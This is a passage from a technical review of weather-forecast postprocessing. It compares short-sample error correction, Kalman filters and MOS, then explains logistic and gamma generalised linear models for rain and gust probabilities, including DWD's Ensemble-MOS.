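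These improvements are large, but they do not show how much the regression contributed. Subtracting a constant would reduce the root-mean-square error by 33% to 46% if the model's bias were 1.1 to 1.6 times the standard deviation of its random error. In Kalnay's small test of the same summer, the continually updated regression with one predictor reduced the typical error by 43%. The comparison is loose because the model and stations were different, but it suggests that a much simpler correction could have achieved a similar reduction.

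A short-memory correction also gains far less when the raw model has little bias. Mass, Baars and colleagues (2006), in *Removal of Systematic Model Bias on a Model Grid*, corrected a regional model over the Pacific Northwest for a year. Its 48-hour temperature forecasts were on average only 0.65 °C too cold. The correction removed about 0.5 °C of this, but the mean absolute error fell by only 8%. (Mass and colleagues had a harder task, since they tested the correction at stations they had not used to calculate it.)

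For reference, Mao and colleagues also scored the MOS forecasts from the Nested Grid Model (NGM) over the same days. The reductions above are relative to the raw RSM, so they do not rank MOC against MOS. A later experiment by Stensrud and Yussouf, which Mass and colleagues describe, did compare a short-sample correction with MOS. For each of 23 ensemble members over New England in summer 2002, they subtracted the member's mean error over the last seven days. The average of the corrected members was about as good as NGM MOS for temperature and better for dew point. However, averaging 23 forecasts also removes some random error, and the NGM was by then an old model, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the development sample's length.

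The Tennessee test covered 34 days. Six sites give 204 forecasts for each lead time, but the cities lie in one region and often share the same weather, so the forecasts provide much less independent evidence than 204 separate cases would. The Wilcoxon test assumes independent pairs, so it will have overstated the significance. July in Tennessee also favours a method that relies on the previous month's errors, because the weather changes less from week to week than it does in winter or spring. The results are good evidence that MOC can remove a large, steady summer bias, but they do not show how it would perform in a season of frequent fronts.

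MOC was also used elsewhere. In Brazil, Hölbig and Machado, in *Aplicação do Método Model Output Calibration para a Correção Estatística*, applied it to a regional version of the Eta model and brought its temperature and humidity forecasts closer to the observations.

### Six predictors from a few weeks of data

Mao and colleagues repeated their experiment with development samples of different lengths. A short sample follows changes in the model's error quickly but gives poorly determined coefficients. Suppose an equation has $J$ predictors, chosen in advance, and $N$ independent cases, and that all the variables are normally distributed. On new days, uncertainty in the coefficients multiplies the typical error by

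$$\sqrt{\frac{(N+1)(N-2)}{N(N-J-2)}}$$

compared with an equation whose coefficients are known exactly. If the predictors are in fact worthless, they will still appear to explain an average of $J/(N-1)$ of the variance in the development sample.

| Cases | Predictors | Variance that worthless predictors seem to explain | Increase in typical error on new days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 8% | 8% |
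| 14 | 6 | 46% | 46% |
| 28 | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 28 | 6 | 22% | 16% |
| 200 | 6 | 3% | 2% |

Subtracting the mean error also carries some uncertainty, but much less. With 28 cases, six predictors have to explain at least 23% of the true variance of the model's error to do better than subtracting the mean error alone. With 14 cases, they have to explain 50%.

Screening makes this worse because it picks the predictors that fit best. With 30 independent, worthless candidates, there is a 79% chance that at least one will pass a significance test at the 5% level. To pass, a candidate has to explain at least 14% of the variance in a sample of 28 cases, or 28% in a sample of 14. Real candidates are correlated with each other (temperatures at neighbouring heights, for example), so they offer fewer chances of a false match. But errors on successive days are also correlated, so the sample contains less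 information than its size suggests. If each day's error has a correlation of 0.3 with the previous day's, 28 days determine the mean error only about as well as 15 independent days would.

The limit of six predictors gives some protection against overfitting, and a strict entry rule gives more. Neilley and Hanson tried a range of thresholds for the adjusted reduction of variance, which includes a penalty for each added predictor. When an error regression failed the threshold, they removed the mean error instead. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.6 cut the share of temperature regressions that qualified from 99% to 12%, and the typical error over eight days fell from 3.99 to 2.77 °C, almost the same as when they removed the mean error throughout. On day 2, 21% of the regressions passed the 0.6 threshold, and using them reduced the error very slightly, from 2.34 to 2.31 °C. These samples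 had 100 days, several times as many as MOC uses.

Short samples can work well when a method has few coefficients to estimate. *Seamless multi-model postprocessing for air temperature forecasts in complex topography* (2020) describes a correction fitted to the last 45 days, a period chosen partly because the models changed often and supported by tests with other lengths. The method has only four coefficients and two inputs, the average and spread of an ensemble, so it does not have to select from 30 candidate inputs.

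A few weeks of data may also contain no example of the event that matters most. Mao and Mueller later built an ozone forecasting system at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, using the same weather model but fitting the ozone equations to two years of data. They report in *An Integrated Forecasting System for Ozone Predictions in Tennessee* that the forecasts were still generally too low on the most polluted days of 2001.

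### When the weather changes

The best argument for a short sample is that a model's errors can persist for days or weeks without being permanent. Mass and colleagues give the example of a model that fails to maintain a shallow layer of cold air near the ground. MOS coefficients reflect the average over several years, so MOS usually cannot compensate, and its temperature forecasts are too high for as long as the cold air lasts. A correction based on recent errors can adjust after a few days.

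The same property makes forecasts worse when the error changes suddenly. According to Du and DiMego (2008), a model may be too warm at a place under high pressure and too cold there under low pressure. Suppose a model has been 2 °C too warm for a month, and a change in the weather then makes it 2 °C too cold. A correction that subtracts the mean error of the last 28 days will still lower the forecasts by 2 °C, leaving them 4 °C too cold. A week later it lowers them by 1 °C, and it stops making them worse only after two weeks. For a 72-hour forecast, each stage comes about three days later, because forecasters cannot calculate the error until the 72 hours have passed.

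In principle a regression can do better if a predictor such as cloud or pressure distinguishes the two situations and both occur in the sample. If either is missing from the sample, the regression has to extrapolate. Suppose the random error has a standard deviation of 2 °C and the forecast temperatures in a 28-day summer sample have a standard deviation of 2.5 °C. The slope then has a standard error of 0.15, which alone adds an uncertainty of 1.2 °C to the correction on a day when the forecast is 8 °C below the sample's average. With 200 days from a whole season and a forecast standard deviation of 6 °C, it would add only 0.2 °C.

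Mass and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by using only errors from similar forecasts. If the model forecasts 70 °F (21 °C), their program averages the most recent errors from days when the model forecast between about 65 and 75 °F. This lets the correction change as soon as the forecast does, provided that temperature is a good guide to the type of weather. The results for July to September 2004 still depended heavily on the station. At Elko, Nevada, where the 48-hour forecasts were consistently too cold, the correction reduced the average error from −2.68 to −1.36 °C. At Olympia, Washington, where the bias was small and changeable, it changed the average error from −0.62 to +0.86 °C.

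### The Kalman filter

A Kalman filter has no window. It updates its estimate after each observation and gives older errors gradually less weight. In its simplest form, forecasters assume that the model's systematic error $m_t$ drifts slightly from day to day, and that the difference $d_t$ they observe between the temperature and the forecast is that systematic error plus random noise:

$$m_t=m_{t-1}+w_t,\qquad d_t=m_t+v_t$$

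Let $W$ be the variance of the daily drift $w_t$, $V$ the variance of the noise $v_t$, and $P$ the variance of the error in the current estimate $\hat m$. After each new observation, the filter computes

$$K_t=\frac{P_{t-1}+W}{P_{t-1}+W+V},\qquad \hat m_t=\hat m_{t-1}+K_t\,(d_t-\hat m_{t-1}),\qquad P_t=(1-K_t)(P_{t-1}+W)$$

The gain $K_t$ is the fraction of the gap between the latest difference and the current estimate that is added to the estimate. It is close to 1 at the start, when the estimate is very uncertain, and then falls. If $V$ is 4 and $W$ is 0.2 (in °C²), the gain settles at 0.2. With that gain, if the estimated correction is −2 °C and today's difference is −3 °C, the new estimate is −2.2 °C. A filter with a constant gain is equivalent to a decaying average. For a gain of 0.2, each day's difference has 80% of the weight of the next day's.

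The following table applies this filter to the example of a model that goes from 2 °C too warm to 2 °C too cold. It shows how many degrees too cold the forecasts are on average, leaving out the delay due to lead time.

| Days of new errors | Raw forecast | Mean of last 14 days | Mean of last 28 days | Kalman filter, gain 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
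| 7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 14 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The filter's faster response makes its estimate noisier. When the model's bias is constant, random noise gives the estimate a standard error of 0.67 °C, compared with 0.53 °C for the 14-day mean and 0.38 °C for the 28-day mean. A smaller $W$ would lower the gain and reduce the noise, but the filter would adjust more slowly.

The filter can also update a whole regression equation. Kalnay calls this "adaptive regression", and it is the method behind the single-predictor test of summer 1997. If $x_t$ holds the day's predictors, the coefficients change by

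$$b_t=b_{t-1}+g_t\,(y_t-x_t'b_{t-1})$$

where the gain $g_t$ is now a column with one entry per coefficient. Its size depends on a matrix $Q$, which sets how far the coefficients may drift each day. If $Q$ is zero, every past case counts equally and the filter converges on the ordinary least-squares equation. The larger $Q$ is, the faster old data lose their influence. In Kalnay's test the filter reached a steady level of error after only a few days. She considers the method particularly good at removing bias, but in general less accurate than regression on a long sample.

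Trials elsewhere support both parts of that judgement. Mass and colleagues cite Homleid's 1995 study of 240 Norwegian sites, where a Kalman filter removed much of the monthly bias but barely changed the standard deviation of the errors. In western Canada, McCollor and Stull looked for corrections that needed no large database (*Hydrometeorological Accuracy Enhancement via Postprocessing of Numerical Weather Forecasts in Complex Terrain*). Their weighted averages and recursive methods clearly reduced the errors of the direct model output.

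### Kalman filter and MOS at 1,150 stations

Most tests of the Kalman filter had used few stations or selected periods. *Effects of Model Resolution and Statistical Postprocessing on Shelter Temperature* (Müller, 2011) compared the filter with MOS at 1,150 stations in central Europe, from the Dutch plains to Alpine summits, over the first 24 hours of each forecast for a year. The filter corrected the systematic error of a single variable and estimated $W$ and $V$ from the previous seven days. The MOS equations drew on about 100 candidate predictors, with one equation per station for all seasons and hours.

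MOS had a mean absolute temperature error below 1.5 °C at more than 1,000 stations. The Kalman filter achieved this at about 750 and the raw forecasts at 400 to 550, depending on the model's grid spacing. On many days the filter was almost as good as MOS on average, but it was much worse on a few days when the weather changed. On a typical day, MOS was better by more than half a degree in about 35% of individual forecasts, and the filter was better by that much in about 20%. Müller had expected the filter to outperform MOS during long spells of high pressure, but found no consecutive days when it did. MOS had a larger advantage for wind speed.

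One reason is that the filter uses only past errors in the variable it corrects. If the model forecasts too much cloud in a valley, MOS can adjust the temperature whenever the forecast includes cloud, while the filter can only apply the average error of recent days. The choice of stations also matters. In *Correction of 2 m-temperature forecasts using Kalman Filtering technique*, Libonati, Trigo and DaCamara reported a typical error of about 1.1 °C with a Kalman filter at 12 Portuguese stations. When Müller applied their approach to the European stations, the error was about 1.8 °C, perhaps because fronts cross central Europe more often.

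Müller's comparison may still overstate the skill of MOS. The model archive covered two and a half years and the scores covered one, but Müller does not say whether the MOS equations were fitted to months outside that year. MOS beat the raw forecast at every station, which least squares guarantees on the data used for fitting but not on new data. The filter could not have been fitted to the errors it was scored on, because it used only errors that had already occurred.

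Reducing the model's grid spacing from 12 to 3 km took about 100 times as much computing and improved the raw forecasts in mountains, but made almost no difference to the MOS forecasts. Corrected 12 km forecasts were better than raw 3 km forecasts even in complex terrain. This result holds only at stations, because MOS needs observations to fit its equations. The latest observations, which had been important predictors for Glahn and Lowry, no longer improved the temperature forecasts.

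Finally, Müller tried refitting the MOS equations every day to the most recent data, much as MOC does. Over 180 days, equations fitted to the last 90 days were more accurate than those fitted to the last 30, but both were less accurate than standard MOS. On some days the refitted equations had a larger average error over all stations than the raw forecasts. This happened with both fitting periods, though less often with 90 days. Müller concluded that daily refitting was not a way to shorten the development period. The result is strong evidence against fitting a full set of MOS predictors to a month of data, but weaker evidence against MOC, which has fewer candidate predictors, keeps at most six, and returns the bias-corrected forecast when none is useful.

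## Warning probabilities in Germany and the move to logistic regression

MOC uses only a month of data, which seldom includes a severe storm. The German weather service, Deutscher Wetterdienst (DWD), needs the probabilities of such storms for its warnings, so its Ensemble-MOS system fits equations to about eight years of forecasts. For yes-or-no events, the system uses logistic regression instead of REEP, the linear method that American developers had applied to rain since 1969.

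### Probabilities below zero

Suppose a linear equation gives the chance of rain from the forecast humidity $h$, in per cent, as $p=-0.20+0.012h$. At a humidity of 10% the chance of rain is −0.08, which is impossible. Logistic regression avoids this by applying the linear formula to the logit, the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=-6+0.08h,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(-6+0.08h)}}$$

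The logit can take any value from minus to plus infinity, and each value corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1.

| Forecast humidity | Linear equation | Logistic equation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.08 | 0.006 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 75% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.88 |

In the linear equation, each extra point of humidity adds 1.2 percentage points to the chance of rain. In the logistic equation, it multiplies the odds by $e^{0.08}$, or 1.083. This adds about 2 percentage points when the chance of rain is 50%, and almost nothing when the chance is close to 0% or 100%.

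Developers who use REEP usually replace negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Glahn (2014), in *A Non-Symmetric Logit Model and Grouped Predictand Category Development*, dislikes this because it can produce many forecasts of exactly 0 or 1, which imply more certainty than the evidence warrants. He concedes that it may not matter much in practice, since services often round their probabilities to the nearest 5 or 10%. REEP equations for different thresholds can also contradict each other, for example by making more than 2 inches of snow likelier than more than 1 inch. Logistic regression keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, but separate logistic equations can still contradict each other.

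### The generalised linear model

Logistic regression is a generalised linear model, a class that Nelder and Wedderburn introduced in 1972. These models combine a probability distribution for the predictand, whose mean $\mu$ depends on the predictors, with a linear predictor, $\eta=b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_Jx_J$. A link function $g$ relates the mean to the linear predictor through $g(\mu)=\eta$.

| | Distribution of the predictand | Link function |
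|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MOS | Normal, with constant variance | $\mu=\eta$ |
| Logistic MOS | 1 with probability $\mu$, otherwise 0 | $\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}=\eta$ |

REEP combines the identity link in the first row with the binary predictand in the second. Other distributions and links suit rain amounts and wind speeds.

Developers fit these models by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable. If the predictand is normal with constant variance, the logarithm of the likelihood is a constant minus a multiple of the sum of squared errors, so maximum likelihood gives the same coefficients as least squares. For yes-or-no events, where $y_n$ is 1 or 0 and $p_n$ is the forecast probability, the log-likelihood is

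$$\ln L=\sum_n\big[y_n\ln p_n+(1-y_n)\ln(1-p_n)\big]$$

This assumes that the outcomes are independent once the predictors are known. To find the maximum, one sets the derivative with respect to each coefficient to zero. When the coefficients change, $p_n$ changes at the rate $p_n(1-p_n)x_n$, where $x_n$ holds the predictors of case $n$. The factor $p_n(1-p_n)$ cancels, which leaves

$$X'(y-p)=0$$

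The normal equations of linear regression have the same form, with $Xb$ in place of $p$. Because the first column of $X$ is all ones, the fitted probabilities add up to the number of events that occurred, so a logistic equation with a constant is unbiased on its development sample. But $p$ is a nonlinear function of the coefficients, so no formula gives the solution directly.

### Fitting by repeated least squares

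The standard method, iteratively reweighted least squares, approaches the solution through a series of linear regressions:

1. Set all coefficients to zero, which makes every probability 0.5.
2. Give each case the weight $w_n=p_n(1-p_n)$ and the working value $z_n=x_n'b+(y_n-p_n)/w_n$. The working value is the case's current logit plus its error, converted to the logit scale.
3. Regress the working values on the predictors by weighted least squares, $b=(X'WX)^{-1}X'Wz$, where $W$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights.
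4. Calculate the new probabilities and return to step 2, until the coefficients stop changing.

The weights correct for the unequal variance that ordinary least squares ignores in REEP. A working value has variance $1/w_n$, which is smallest when the probability is near 0.5, so those cases get the most weight.

In the earlier REEP example, the forecast humidity was below a threshold on 120 days, 12 of them wet, and above it on 80 days, 48 of them wet. The logistic fit below uses the same data.

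| Pass | Chance of rain below the threshold | Chance of rain above it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.168 | 0.599 |
| 2 | 0.110 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.600 |

The first pass is an ordinary regression because all the weights are equal. It reproduces the REEP equation on a different scale, with each logit equal to four times the difference between the REEP probability and 0.5. Later passes turn this straight line into the logistic curve. The final probabilities here equal REEP's because one binary predictor allows only two forecasts, and both methods match them to the observed frequencies. With a continuous predictor or several predictors, the results differ.

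### The cost of updating

Canada's UMOS could refit its equations every week without keeping the original data, because linear regression needs only the sums $\sum x_nx_n'$ and $\sum x_ny_n$. Logistic regression needs $\sum w_nx_nx_n'$, where the weights $w_n$ depend on the coefficients. Whenever the coefficients change, each case needs a new weight, which can't be applied once the cases have been summed. The working values also change with each iteration of the fit.

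A service that wants exact updates must therefore keep the raw cases. For a predictand with 35 candidate predictors, UMOS stored 703 numbers, whereas eight years of daily cases come to about 105,000. A modern computer can easily store that many, but each refit must go through the cases several times, and screening multiplies the work. A service could instead keep the weighted sums from the last full fit and add only the new cases. The old cases would then keep outdated weights, so the result would be approximate and get worse as the coefficients changed. If every predictor is binary, as in the example, it is enough to keep counts of wet and dry days for each combination of predictor values, but ten binary predictors have 1,024 combinations.

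### Logistic against linear regression for rain

In 2002 Applequist and colleagues compared six statistical methods for forecasting the probability of precipitation, using data from four cold seasons. NOAA's training slide *Brier skill scores for six statistical methods for 3 precipitation thresholds* reports that logistic regression had higher Brier skill scores than linear regression. Applequist and colleagues used thresholds of 0.25, 1.25 and 2.5 mm and left out heavier amounts because they did not expect enough cases for a meaningful result, so the test does not cover the events for which warnings matter most.

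In the United States, Charba and Samplatsky got the opposite result in *High-Resolution GFS-Based MOS Quantitative Precipitation Forecasts on a 4-km Grid*. They had radar and gauge estimates at about 420,000 grid points, whereas earlier MOS equations had relied on about 300 stations with reliable gauges. In limited tests on six-hour rainfall, they found logistic regression feasible even with samples this large, but linear regression, with objective screening of many candidate predictors, gave slightly better probabilities.

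The two results are compatible if good predictors can provide some of the same benefit as the logistic curve. Charba and Samplatsky's candidates included products of a model forecast and a local quantity, such as the terrain or the usual frequency of rain. A product lets the same forecast have a different effect in different places, which neither method allows by itself. Logistic regression should therefore help most when an equation has only a few simple predictors. Glahn thinks such equations have become more practical, because models now forecast many surface variables well enough that one or two predictors contain most of the information. The extra computing that logistic regression needs also matters less when there are fewer predictors to choose.

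### The German Ensemble-MOS

DWD has 37 kinds of weather warning, from fog to extreme gales. *Statistical postprocessing of ensemble forecasts for severe weather at Deutscher Wetterdienst* (Hess, 2020) describes the system that supplies probabilities for them. Its main input is a 20-member ensemble with a grid spacing of 2.2 km, which DWD runs every three hours. The system also corrects the ECMWF ensemble out to ten days. The archive of both ensembles begins in December 2010, and the observations come from more than 320 stations in and around Germany.

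Ensemble-MOS derives about 150 predictands from these observations. It uses linear regression for quantities such as temperature and gust speed, and logistic regression for events such as thunderstorms. For each quantity, another linear equation forecasts the size of the error. This equation is fitted to the absolute errors of past corrected forecasts.

The predictors describe the ensemble as a whole, mainly through its mean and spread. Correcting each member separately would make the forecasts look too certain. With a regression slope of 0.6, members that differed by 5 °C before correction would differ by only 3 °C afterwards. The slope falls at longer lead times, so the corrected members would move closer together as the forecast became less certain.

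Screening chose the spread less often than Hess had expected. The spread was often too small and varied too little to indicate the error of a particular forecast. Strong gusts are harder to forecast than light ones, so for rain and gusts the forecast value already indicates the likely error, and the spread adds little.

There are more than 300 candidate predictors, and an equation keeps at most ten. A significance test at the usual 5% level would admit about 15 of 300 worthless candidates, so Hess divides a level of 0.18 by the number of candidates, which gives 0.0006 for each. For logistic equations, a full fit for every candidate would take too long. The program instead calculates how strongly each standardised candidate is related to the current errors,

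$$\left|\sum_n (y_n-p_n)\frac{x_n}{s_x}\right|$$

where $s_x$ is the candidate's standard deviation. This is the slope of the log-likelihood at the moment the candidate enters with a coefficient of zero. The program picks the candidate with the steepest slope and only then refits the equation, so it ranks candidates in much the same way as linear screening does.

Some predictors are themselves corrected forecasts, so the program has to evaluate its equations in a fixed order. In the equations for hourly gusts, the corrected forecast of mean wind speed carried 36% of the total weight, and the corrected gust forecast for the previous hour carried 12%.

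### Gusts too rare for any one station

A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten events for each predictor in a logistic equation. With fewer, a predictor may perfectly separate events from non-events by chance. The likelihood then keeps rising as the coefficient grows, so the fit does not converge.

Severe weather is often too rare to satisfy this rule at a single station. A German rain gauge records more than 15 mm in an hour only about once a year, so eight years of data contain about eight events, too few for even one predictor. Hess groups stations with similar climates into nine zones, such as the coast, the northern plain and the high mountains, and fits one equation per zone for rare events. A zone of 35 stations would have about 280 such events in eight years, though many would come from the same storms.

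For the strongest gusts even a zone is too small. DWD has eight warning thresholds, from 12.9 to 38.6 m/s, but the strongest gust in the training data for one zone in the northern plain was 25.4 m/s. An equation fitted to that zone alone would have no event to learn from at the highest thresholds. Hess therefore splits the task in two. First, a linear equation for each station forecasts the speed of the gust. Then a single logistic equation for the whole country converts that speed into the probability of exceeding a threshold:

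$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c_0+c_1\hat y)}}$$

Here the corrected gust speed $\hat y$ is the only predictor. The first step accounts for local conditions, and the second can use storms from every station.

For the threshold of 13.9 m/s, the fitted coefficients were −17.74 and 1.30 one hour ahead and −12.51 and 0.92 sixteen hours ahead. Both curves reach 50% at almost the same speed, just under 13.7 m/s, but the sixteen-hour curve is flatter. A corrected forecast of 12 m/s gives a probability of about 10% at one hour and 18% at sixteen, while a forecast of 16 m/s gives about 95% and 90%. To make the probabilities more stable, Hess replaces the separate widths of these curves with a smooth function of lead time, and ignores small differences between times of day.

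Six years of data from all stations and model runs combined contained more than 130 gusts above 38.6 m/s, ample for one predictor under the rule of ten. However, most of these gusts came from coastal and mountain stations. The method assumes that a corrected forecast of, say, 35 m/s has the same distribution of errors in Berlin as on an Alpine summit, and the data for Berlin are not enough to confirm this.

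Hess's verification supports the system more for ordinary gusts than for extreme ones. The corrected speeds had almost no bias at any level from 2011 to 2016, but he used those data to fit the equations. In May to July 2016, which he left out of the fit, the speeds had almost no bias up to about 20 m/s. Over the same three months, at 18 stations in northern Germany, the system's probabilities of gusts above 7.7 m/s were reliable, while the raw ensemble's were much too high. But 7.7 m/s is well below the lowest warning threshold, and the storms that bring the highest gusts come mostly in winter. Hess cites two studies, from 2016 and 2017, that found automated gust warnings about as good as those of human forecasters, but the automated warnings combined corrected forecasts from several models.

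### A long record or an unchanged model

The need for enough rare events in the data also determined how DWD handles model changes. In May 2018 it reduced the grid spacing of its ensemble from 2.8 to 2.2 km and updated the terrain. It could rerun the new version for only one past year. Hess added these reforecasts to the archive, along with a binary predictor marking the date of the change, and found only insignificant improvements over equations fitted to the old version alone. He concluded that for rare events a longer record matters more than an unchanged model.

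The binary predictor gives an equation one constant before the change and another after it. In the earlier example of a model whose 2 °C bias disappears, the predictor would remove the obsolete correction. It would not correct a slope, or an error that occurs only in certain weather.

Primo, Schulz and colleagues call the system ModelMIX in *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts* (2024). When a new model replaced the old one in February 2021, the developers again marked the change with a binary predictor and gave each new case double weight. Unlike UMOS, ModelMIX kept all the old data, back to 2010. It had about a million equations, which DWD's computer could evaluate in under two minutes. It was not yet in full operation in early 2024.

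### Thresholds that cannot contradict each other

Hess fits a separate logistic curve for each gust threshold. If two curves have different slopes, they must cross, and beyond that point they give the higher threshold a greater probability of being exceeded than the lower one. This implies a negative probability of a gust between the two thresholds.

In 2009 Daniel Wilks proposed extended logistic regression, which fits all thresholds in one equation by making the threshold a predictor. If $q$ is the threshold and $x'b$ the linear predictor, then

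$$\ln\frac{P(y>q)}{P(y\le q)}=x'b-a\,g(q)$$

where $a$ is positive and $g$ is an increasing function, such as the square root. Raising the threshold can only lower the probability, whatever the forecast. To fit the equation, developers can enter each past case once for every threshold, with a 1 if the observation exceeded it and a 0 if not.

As a constructed example, let the right-hand side be $0.5+\sqrt f-1.5\sqrt q$, where $f$ is the model's rainfall forecast and both $f$ and $q$ are in millimetres.

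| Model forecast | Chance of more than 1 mm | More than 4 mm | More than 16 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 50% | 18% | 1% |
| 9 mm | 88% | 62% | 8% |

The same equation gives the chance of exceeding 7 mm, or any other amount, even if the fit did not include that threshold. It therefore describes a complete probability distribution for the rainfall.

The drawbacks are that every threshold has the same slope and that the developer must choose a suitable $g$. Glahn tested this on 12-hour precipitation at 24 stations in the Pacific Northwest, with six thresholds from a trace to 1 inch. The predictor was the cube root of the model's forecast in millimetres. The curves fitted well when he used the thresholds on the same cube-root scale, but not when he used them directly in inches. His alternative keeps the common slope but gives each threshold its own constant. This also prevents the curves from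 crossing, but it gives no probabilities for amounts between the thresholds. The extended equation had three coefficients and the alternative had seven, compared with twelve for six separate equations. On the development data, the reduction of variance was 0.5804 for the extended equation and 0.5805 for the alternative.

In Glahn's data, the separate curves crossed only where the probabilities were so close to 0 or 1 that it made no practical difference. Combining all thresholds in one equation helped more with heavy rain. When he added a term to the separate equations to let the curves bend, the predicted probability of more than 1 inch began to decrease as the model forecast more rain, because the sample had so few cases of heavy rain. In the combined equation, the heavy-rain curve took its shape from the more common amounts and became realistic again.

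Messner, Mayr and colleagues (2013), in *Extending Extended Logistic Regression for Ensemble Post-Processing*, found a similar advantage in wind and rain forecasts for Paris and Vienna. With nine thresholds, the separate equations needed 27 coefficients, compared with four for the extended equation, and usually scored worse. When the training data for Vienna were cut to 50 days, the separate equations lost the most skill, and for wind they did worse than the raw ensemble. A version with a constant for each threshold matched or slightly beat the extended equation. Messner and colleagues recommend it when users need only fixed thresholds and the record is long enough.

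### Information lost in a yes-or-no record

Any method that fits only ones and zeros discards some of the information in the data. For a threshold of 25 m/s, a gust of 24 m/s and a calm hour are both recorded as 0, although the gust is much better evidence of when strong gusts occur. Baggio and Muzy (2026) measured the effect of this loss in *Forecasting rare exceedance events* by comparing a model that forecasts the yes-or-no event directly with one that learns the whole distribution of the variable and calculates the probability from it.

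They first worked out a simple case in which the weather is a predictable mean plus normal random error of known variance. As the event becomes rarer, the ratio of the squared error in the distribution model's probabilities to that in the direct model's shrinks roughly in proportion to $p\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the event's overall frequency. Lowering the frequency from 5% to 0.5% therefore cuts the ratio by a factor of five to six. This happens because the direct model's fit depends mainly on the events, which become scarce, while the distribution model is fitted to every observation.

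They then tested both approaches on real forecasts for south-eastern France, at 278 stations for wind and 268 for hourly rain. Both models were neural networks with the same inputs and internal structure, and differed only in their output and in what they were trained to fit. The table gives the logarithmic score for forecasts six hours ahead. This score is the log-likelihood above divided by the number of cases, with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

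| | Approximate frequency of the event | Direct model | Distribution model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 5% | 0.129 | 0.111 |
| Wind speed | 0.5% | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| Hourly rain | 4% | 0.104 | 0.093 |
| Hourly rain | 0.4% | 0.031 | 0.019 |

The distribution model improved the score by 11 to 14% for the more common events and by about 40% for the rarer ones. For the rarest rain events, the direct model's six-hour forecasts had a Brier skill score below zero, so a constant forecast of the long-term frequency would have been better.

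The scores probably overstate the skill of both models somewhat. Baggio and Muzy included in the scores the days they used to decide when to stop training, and they assigned dates to training and testing at random, so a test day could fall between two training days with similar weather. Since both models had this advantage, it is unlikely to explain the gap between them. The networks are more flexible than a logistic equation with one predictor, so the size of the gap may not carry over to MOS.

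Hess's two-step method already avoids part of the loss, because its first step learns from the full range of gust speeds and only its second step, which fits a simple curve, uses the ones and zeros. Learning the whole distribution avoids more of the loss but requires a suitable family of distributions. Baggio and Muzy got similar results for rain with three families, each with a separate probability for dry hours, but they warn that a badly chosen family could eliminate the advantage.

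## Rain amounts and wind gusts with generalised linear models

Forecasting the whole distribution of rain or wind requires a family of distributions that resembles the observations, and the normal distribution used in ordinary MOS suits neither. Rainfall is never negative, is exactly zero on many days and occasionally reaches many times its average. Gusts are never negative either, and the strongest are much further above the average than the weakest are below it. For both, the likely error grows with the forecast, but a normal distribution with constant variance gives every forecast the same margin of error. After a forecast of 1 mm of rain, the gauge may record nothing or 4 mm, whereas after a forecast of 20 mm it may record 5 mm or 50 mm.

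### A two-part model for rain

The usual solution for rain is to fit two generalised linear models. A logistic equation gives the probability $p$ that the day will be wet. A second equation, fitted only to wet days, gives the distribution of the amount. For the amount, developers commonly choose the gamma distribution, which covers only positive values. With mean $\mu$ and shape $k$, its density is

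$$f(y)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\left(\frac{k}{\mu}\right)^{k}y^{k-1}e^{-ky/\mu}$$

where the gamma function $\Gamma(k)$ makes the total probability 1. The standard deviation is $\mu/\sqrt k$, so the spread grows in proportion to the mean. The log link, $\ln\mu=c_0+c_1x$, keeps the mean positive, and each extra unit of the predictor multiplies the expected amount by $e^{c_1}$.

Developers can fit the two parts separately, because the log-likelihood is the sum of a term for whether each day was wet and a term for the amounts on wet days. For the amounts, maximum likelihood requires

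$$\sum_n \frac{y_n-\mu_n}{\mu_n}\,x_n=0$$

so the fit depends on relative errors. An error of 2 mm on a day with an expected 4 mm counts as much as an error of 10 mm on a day with an expected 20 mm. In ordinary least squares the wettest days would dominate.

As a constructed example, let $f$ be the model's rainfall forecast in millimetres, and let the fitted equations be

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=-1.5+\sqrt f,\qquad \ln\mu=0.7+0.35\sqrt f$$

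with a shape of 1. The chance that a wet day brings more than 10 mm is then simply $e^{-10/\mu}$, and multiplying by $p$ gives the overall chance.

| Model forecast | Chance of a wet day | Mean amount if wet | Chance of over 10 mm if wet | Overall chance of over 10 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 38% | 2.9 mm | 3% | 1% |
| 9 mm | 82% | 5.8 mm | 18% | 14% |
| 25 mm | 97% | 11.6 mm | 42% | 41% |

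For the forecast of 9 mm, a normal distribution with the same overall mean and standard deviation would give a 17% chance of more than 10 mm, which is roughly right. But it would also give a 20% chance of negative rainfall and put the chance of more than 30 mm at about 1 in 250,000, compared with 1 in 225 for the two-part model.

This approach has many variations. *Double zero-inflated spatio-temporal modeling of daily precipitation under detection thresholds* (2026) replaces the logistic curve with a probit curve, which is based on the normal distribution, and keeps the gamma distribution with a log link. *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* (2013) describes a version that applies the gamma distribution to the cube root of the amount. *Probabilistic quantitative precipitation field forecasting using a two-stage spatial model* (2009) forecasts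 rain over a whole map by adding two spatially correlated random fields, one for where it rains and one for how much, so that neighbouring places get similar weather.

Other methods have only one part. *Machine learning models for daily rainfall forecasting in Northern Tropical Africa* (2024) replaces every zero with a small positive amount and fits a single gamma regression. The amount chosen hardly affects the coefficients, because an observation enters the equation above only through $y_n-\mu_n$. However, the regression outputs a single number, which a separate step has to turn into a distribution. *Parametric post-processing of dual-resolution precipitation forecasts* (2022) instead shifts a gamma distribution partly below zero and treats the probability below zero as the chance of a dry day.

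### Stochastic MOS for British rainfall

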